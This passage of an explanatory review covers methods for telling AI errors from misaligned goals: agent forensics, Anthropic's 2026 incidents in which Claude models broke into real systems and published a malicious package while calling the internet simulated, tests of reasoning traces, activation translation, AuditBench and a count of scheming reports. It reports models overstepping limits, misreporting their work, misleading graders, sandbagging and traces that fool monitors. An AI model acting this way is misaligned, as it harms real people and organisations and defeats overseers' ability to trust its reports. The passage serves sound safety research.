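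In all of these cases, someone could isolate the cause by editing a prompt. They don't show how well the tools work when no prompt edit can isolate the cause, such as when an observer wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model.

### Investigating a stronger agent

The forensics researchers expect their approach to work on powerful AI systems, but not on superintelligence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a weaker investigator can still learn a great deal about a stronger agent by watching it in many altered situations. The researchers think the method matters most for early powerful systems, because good evidence that one of them was scheming could persuade developers to take more demanding precautions before building the next.

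The investigator decides what the agent sees and can rerun the agent with no memory of earlier attempts. An agent pretending to be confused has to respond to each change as a confused agent would, without knowing what other copies of it have done. Wang and colleagues used this kind of control to build an adversary that exposed KataGo's errors at Go, even though human amateurs could beat the adversary. But KataGo wasn't trying to hide anything, and everyone knew its goal.

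A capable agent with a harmful goal would probably pursue it where it had an innocent excuse. If investigators reconstructed an incident, the agent might recognise the reconstruction and behave well. It might also underperform on purpose, so that people mistake a deliberate act for a lack of skill. If such an agent stops a behaviour when investigators clarify the instructions, that is weak evidence that it was confused, because it can tell what the clarification is for.

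Investigators also need to reproduce the incident, which requires at least a full record of what the agent read and wrote and a copy of the files from that time. If the agent used live websites or other outside services that have since changed, investigators would have to simulate them.

Nobody yet knows how often these investigations reach the right answer, because in most cases the true motive is unknown. The forensics researchers suggest testing the method on pairs of agents that appear to do the same thing for different reasons. They tried a rough version in which each agent has to repay a friend, and its records show the money going to an email address one letter different from the friend's. One agent had secret instructions to send the money there. The other repaid the friend, and the researchers swapped the addresses in its records afterwards. A good investigation should incriminate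 only the first agent.

Even a well-run test can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of. The investigators in these cases found most of their explanations by reading the models' reasoning. Few people would have guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 took news stories for an attack, or that DeepSeek R1 wanted to agree with an earlier copy of itself. A superhuman agent may have reasons that are much harder to guess, and if its reasoning becomes unreadable, investigators will need another way to decide which changes to try.

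## The agent's reasoning, its internal states and the 2026 security incidents

The investigators found most of those explanations in the models' reasoning traces. In July 2026 Anthropic also relied on traces to explain why some of its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. By September it had changed its explanation, after experiments that tested the traces.

### Anthropic's two explanations

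The break-ins happened during security exercises in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. On 30 July Anthropic reported three such incidents and described them as closer to operational failures. In their traces, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, so they appear to have attacked real targets believing that these were part of the exercise.

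Anthropic was less sure a month later, when *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed to motivated reasoning and recklessness but also partly blamed the exercises. A model that has been told it can't reach the internet has a reason to doubt that the systems it reaches are real, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. The company had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

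In September Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned. The models had shown *biased reasoning*, reading evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. The company also wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said it believed.

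Under Google DeepMind's distinction, the July explanation describes a mistake, because it attributes the recorded actions to a false statement about the models' surroundings. The September explanation attributes the same actions to how the models treat evidence and weigh harm, and so describes misalignment.

Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to staff and a wide range of transcripts for METR's own investigation, initially for eight weeks. Separately, METR published a review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the August risk report.

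### Asking copies to judge the same evidence

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that inspect new packages, and the model then entered one company's database. At one point it wrote in its trace that the repository "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that publishing to the real repository would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

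To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output that it had received, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original trace, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence as real in three cases, which the company gives as 1% of all actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the other 27%. (Three cases are 1% of about 300 actions, and the run had almost 1,900, so the percentages probably cover only some of them.)

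The comparison isn't quite fair to the original Mythos 5, which had to raise the matter itself, whereas the researchers asked the copies directly. This makes little difference, because even when Mythos 5 took a view, it called the evidence real only about once in 73 cases. Context is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Mythos 5 knew that its exercise had begun in a simulation. A good simulation also produces output that looks real, so a careful agent could reasonably dismiss any one sign.

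An agent that saw many signs that it was on the real internet couldn't reasonably dismiss all of them. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that it's in a simulation, and each sign is only twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven independent signs, it should think it's more likely than not on the real internet, and after ten it should be 91% sure.

In a second incident, an unreleased research model of similar ability spent about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) testing whether its internet was real, and concluded that it was in a replica of the whole internet. The evidence was mixed, since security certificates were genuine but some replies came back implausibly fast. Copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original judged that 31% did. When the researchers replayed its deliberation, the model reached the wrong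 conclusion 75% of the time, so the error wasn't a chance result of one run.

The timing of Mythos 5's answers also suggests bias. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might about 88% of the time. Within 200 actions the rate had fallen to about 15%, and it was near zero when the package went out, even though signs that the internet was real had kept appearing. The rate rose again to about 40% after the system replaced the earlier text with a summary, so the answers depended partly on what the model had just been reading.

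### What changed when the evidence changed

The researchers then edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there, a counterfactual test like those in the previous section.

| Model | What the researchers added or changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
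| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before it acted | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |
| Research model | A fictitious company name in place of a real one | It backed off in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
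| Research model | Permission to abandon a broken task, offered when its target went down | It gave up in 100% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | It continued in 67% of runs, against 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | It continued in 23% of runs, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction that access was prohibited | It continued in 0% of runs |

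Under the July explanation, Mythos 5 should hold back as signs accumulate that the internet is real. Instead, it wrote about its doubts far more often but carried on at the same rate. In one continuation, it described the repository as either real or a very complete simulation and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

The results with reminders suggest another influence, which Anthropic calls momentum. The model usually obeyed an instruction that came last, but obeyed it less often after three turns of its own activity. The researchers didn't rerun the incident from the beginning, so some of the misbehaviour in all these tests may come from the model continuing what it finds itself doing.

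In the original run, the research model stopped once it recognised a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, each lasting up to ten actions. It might have stopped later in the others. An observer who had only the original transcript would have thought much better of the model's judgement.

### Is motivated reasoning an error or a goal?

Mythos 5's reading of the evidence was an error by Arbital's definition of epistemic efficiency, because someone who had followed the run for a while could have predicted which way it would misread the next sign. Confusion alone should sometimes make a model stop unnecessarily, but nearly all of Mythos 5's misreadings allowed it to continue, which suggests that its aim of finishing the exercise influenced its conclusions.

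Whether the attack itself was an error depends on how much weight the model's goal gives to harm. Suppose finishing the exercise adds 1 point and attacking a real system subtracts 10. The model should then go ahead only if it puts the chance that the target is real below 10%. If the evidence supports 90% but the model reasons its way down to 5%, it expects to gain half a point when the evidence implies an expected loss of 8, and the attack is an error by its own goal. If attacking a real system subtracts only half a point, the model should go ahead whatever it believes about the target. The false belief then makes no difference, and the attack isn't an error, though the model's developers would still call it misaligned.

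The edited transcripts don't fully support either version. The model dropped its plan when it read a single line stating that the host was real, which it wouldn't have done if it hardly cared about real systems. But if it cared a great deal, it should have responded to the weaker signs too, unless its written doubts amounted to very small probabilities. In one follow-up, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. The best explanation is that the model both gives possible harm too little weight and underestimates how likely the harm is.

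The models didn't seem to be pursuing attacks for their own sake. When the research model had permission to abandon the task just after its target went down, it always did. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort an impossible exercise eight times before the session ended, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working. These models all had a strong drive to finish and no approved way to stop.

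Training could have produced the bias without giving Mythos 5 any harmful aim. Developers train models largely in simulated environments, so a model that assumes its environment is simulated will usually be right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found it using this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's card. Those episodes really were simulated, so the assumption became an error only when the model carried it onto the real internet.

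The company also compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had received more alignment training, some of which rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, biased reasoning averaged 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the other. Learning to accept failure teaches a model little about recognising a simulation, so if that part of the training caused the improvement, the pressure to finish was probably one source of the bias. But the comparison used only 12 invented scenarios, and the extra training also covered other things.

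Armstrong warned that an agent's beliefs, preferences and biases might be too tangled to separate, and motivated reasoning is a clear example. An observer can still test which fix works. Better evidence should correct an honest misreading, but it barely changed what Mythos 5 did. Giving the research model permission to stop worked well, though the researchers also promised it wouldn't be penalised, which may have mattered as much as the permission.

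### How far to trust a reasoning trace

Claude Opus 4.7's trace was a much better guide to its behavior than Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 had mistaken a real company for the fictional target of its exercise. It wrote openly that the website and its users were real, but took the site to be part of the exercise. If it attacked because of that belief, more proof that the company was real shouldn't have stopped it, but signs that it lacked permission should have, and both predictions held. Mythos 5's trace suggested that whether the internet was real mattered a great deal to its decisions, yet quite strong evidence that it was real made no difference to what it did.

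A trace can therefore give the correct cause of an action in one model and the wrong cause in another from the same developer. The only way to tell the two cases apart was to treat each trace as a hypothesis and test its predictions.

Questioning a model afterwards may not reveal what it considered when it acted. Opus 4.7 said it was authorised to access the company's system in 75% of its answers. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. It may have already known this, or the question may have made it consider permission for the first time. The second seems more likely, because permission came up in its trace only 1.5% of the time in replays.

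Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming complete certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a settled belief. The research model's answers also didn't match its actions. In 225 of 300 responses, it said it wouldn't proceed if it knew the target was real, but in 210 of those it continued the task, usually by arguing that the target wasn't real or by narrowing what it would do.

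Misleading reasoning traces can also fool the systems that watch for misbehaviour. Anthropic ran a language-model monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged about 1% of the actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%, because it no longer saw the claims that the environment was simulated. But hiding the traces isn't a general solution. In the research model's transcript, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

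Training can make traces even less reliable. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their traces in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because a model trained that way may learn to hide its reasoning. If a developer penalises alarming thoughts, the model could keep having them but stop writing them down.

Anthropic still trusts traces and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience makes it reasonable to use them first, but it is a weaker reason to believe them when they conflict with an experiment, as Mythos 5's trace did.

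### Translating a model's internal states

While a language model works, it represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate them into text. One copy of the model turns an activation *h* into a few short descriptions, and a second copy tries to rebuild *h* from those descriptions alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared difference between *h* and the rebuilt version. The researchers measure success by

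share of variation explained = 1 − average squared error / variance of *h*,

which is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The second copy is never given the original text, so the description must carry much of the information in the activation. But training doesn't directly reward the description for being true. It stays readable mostly because both copies are first trained on summaries that another Claude model wrote. The description's words for beliefs and intentions therefore come from that model, and nobody can check them against the activation directly, which is the same problem as labelling the parts of an algorithm.

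Researchers can check whether changing a description changes the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at that point suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The model stopped writing "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

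In one case, the method made a suspicious act look more like an error. Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The method's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the word where it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate technique that traces causes inside the model also showed that the earlier answer influenced its response more than the tool's result did.

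In a contrasting case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason for this, but the descriptions referred to misleading whoever would grade the work. An observer who saw only the program might have taken the false line for carelessness.

The method can also pick up suspicions of being tested that a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description showed such a suspicion. On 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, no transcript voiced the suspicion. The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing tests. Because nobody can observe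 what the model suspected, the researchers also rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

The descriptions contain many invented claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes are more often right than details, and claims that recur at several points are more often right than those that appear once. These checks cover claims about what a model has read, which anyone can compare with the text. It is harder to measure how often the method invents a motive. The method can also miss things the model openly wrote. On a blackmail test, it sampled only 50 points of a long response and so found less suspicion than the response contained.

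Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the method's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for a run that really was simulated. In 4% of the follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalising, but a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" might simply describe an answer that argues for continuing.

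An observer can detect that a model suspects it is being tested without knowing how that suspicion affects its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states linked awareness of a test to one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

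The same question makes it harder to tell whether newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic recorded severely harmful acts in 82% of runs for Mythos 5, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. The test may therefore count some sensible conduct as misbehaviour. It may also fail to show what the models would do if they mistook a real environment for a fake one.

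In tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain those runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether later models did better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested.

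### Auditing models whose secrets are known

Nobody can score these methods on cases where the true motive is unknown, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* from models whose hidden behaviours they had chosen. They trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess.

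An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. In each attempt it questioned the model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
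| Conversation, plus a helper that wrote many texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |

The investigator did best with a tool that uses only the models' behaviour. Tools that read or change internal states raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly against confessing. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Those two types differ in how the models learned the behaviour as well as in how they learned to keep it secret, so the gap doesn't come from the secrecy training alone.

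A tool could reveal useful evidence and still not help the investigator. One tool described a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Altering the activations was worse than using no tool, because it made models admit to misalignment they didn't have and the investigator pursued these false leads. An observer who pressed a real agent for an honest explanation could also be misled by false admissions.

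The success rates are also generous because an investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The other nine could be wrong, and a developer who had only the ten guesses wouldn't know which one to believe. The planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because the researchers taught each one directly and narrowly. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest investigator available.

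The scoring leaves out the hardest part of telling errors from goals, which is finding out why a model behaves as it does. An investigator who reports that a model invents citations has found the planted behaviour, whether the model does it to impress people or because it can't tell real papers from plausible ones. A separate audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to testing for the reason. Their investigator had to discover that a model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, were attempts to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers. Investigators with access to the model's internal states could work this out without seeing its training data. Internal states may therefore be more useful for explaining a behaviour than for finding it, though that result comes from one deliberately trained model.

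### Counting incidents when the cause is unclear

Outside the laboratory, observers often have only a screenshot. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They were looking for *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its users or developers don't want, and also counted related behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned. One language model discarded most of the posts, and a second, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to "default to mundane error" if it couldn't tell scheming from an ordinary mistake.

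A post counted as an incident if it scored at least 5, which required ordinary explanations to be less plausible than scheming or related behaviour. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A threshold of 6 would have excluded about three quarters of the incidents.

Assuming error by default makes sense when deciding whether to accuse a particular system, but it distorts the total across many reports. If each of 100 reports of deleted files has a 40% chance that the agent knowingly disobeyed, error is the better explanation for every report. Applying the rule therefore gives a total of zero incidents, although about 40 of the agents probably did disobey. For this reason, the number of posts below the threshold can't serve as a count of honest errors.

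Even with the rule, the true number of incidents could be lower than 698, because people post what shocks them, some screenshots may be fake, and the scoring model can misjudge. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scoring model on 52 posts, where it agreed with two human experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Yet the incidents they describe include a coding agent that misread an instruction to clear a cache and wiped a user's entire drive. They accept that poor understanding may explain such cases better than scheming. They advise extra caution when the evidence is mainly a reasoning trace, because a trace that sounds like scheming may not reflect what drove the model.

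Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. The same rule applied throughout, so it can't by itself explain the difference. More people were using AI agents, the agents were doing more, and users may have become better at documenting what went wrong.

The rule could still affect the trend as models improve. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect lack of ability to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour. A judge who agrees would score a deleted file as an error one year and, because the model is stronger, as scheming the next. The count of scheming cases would then rise even if the agents behaved as before.
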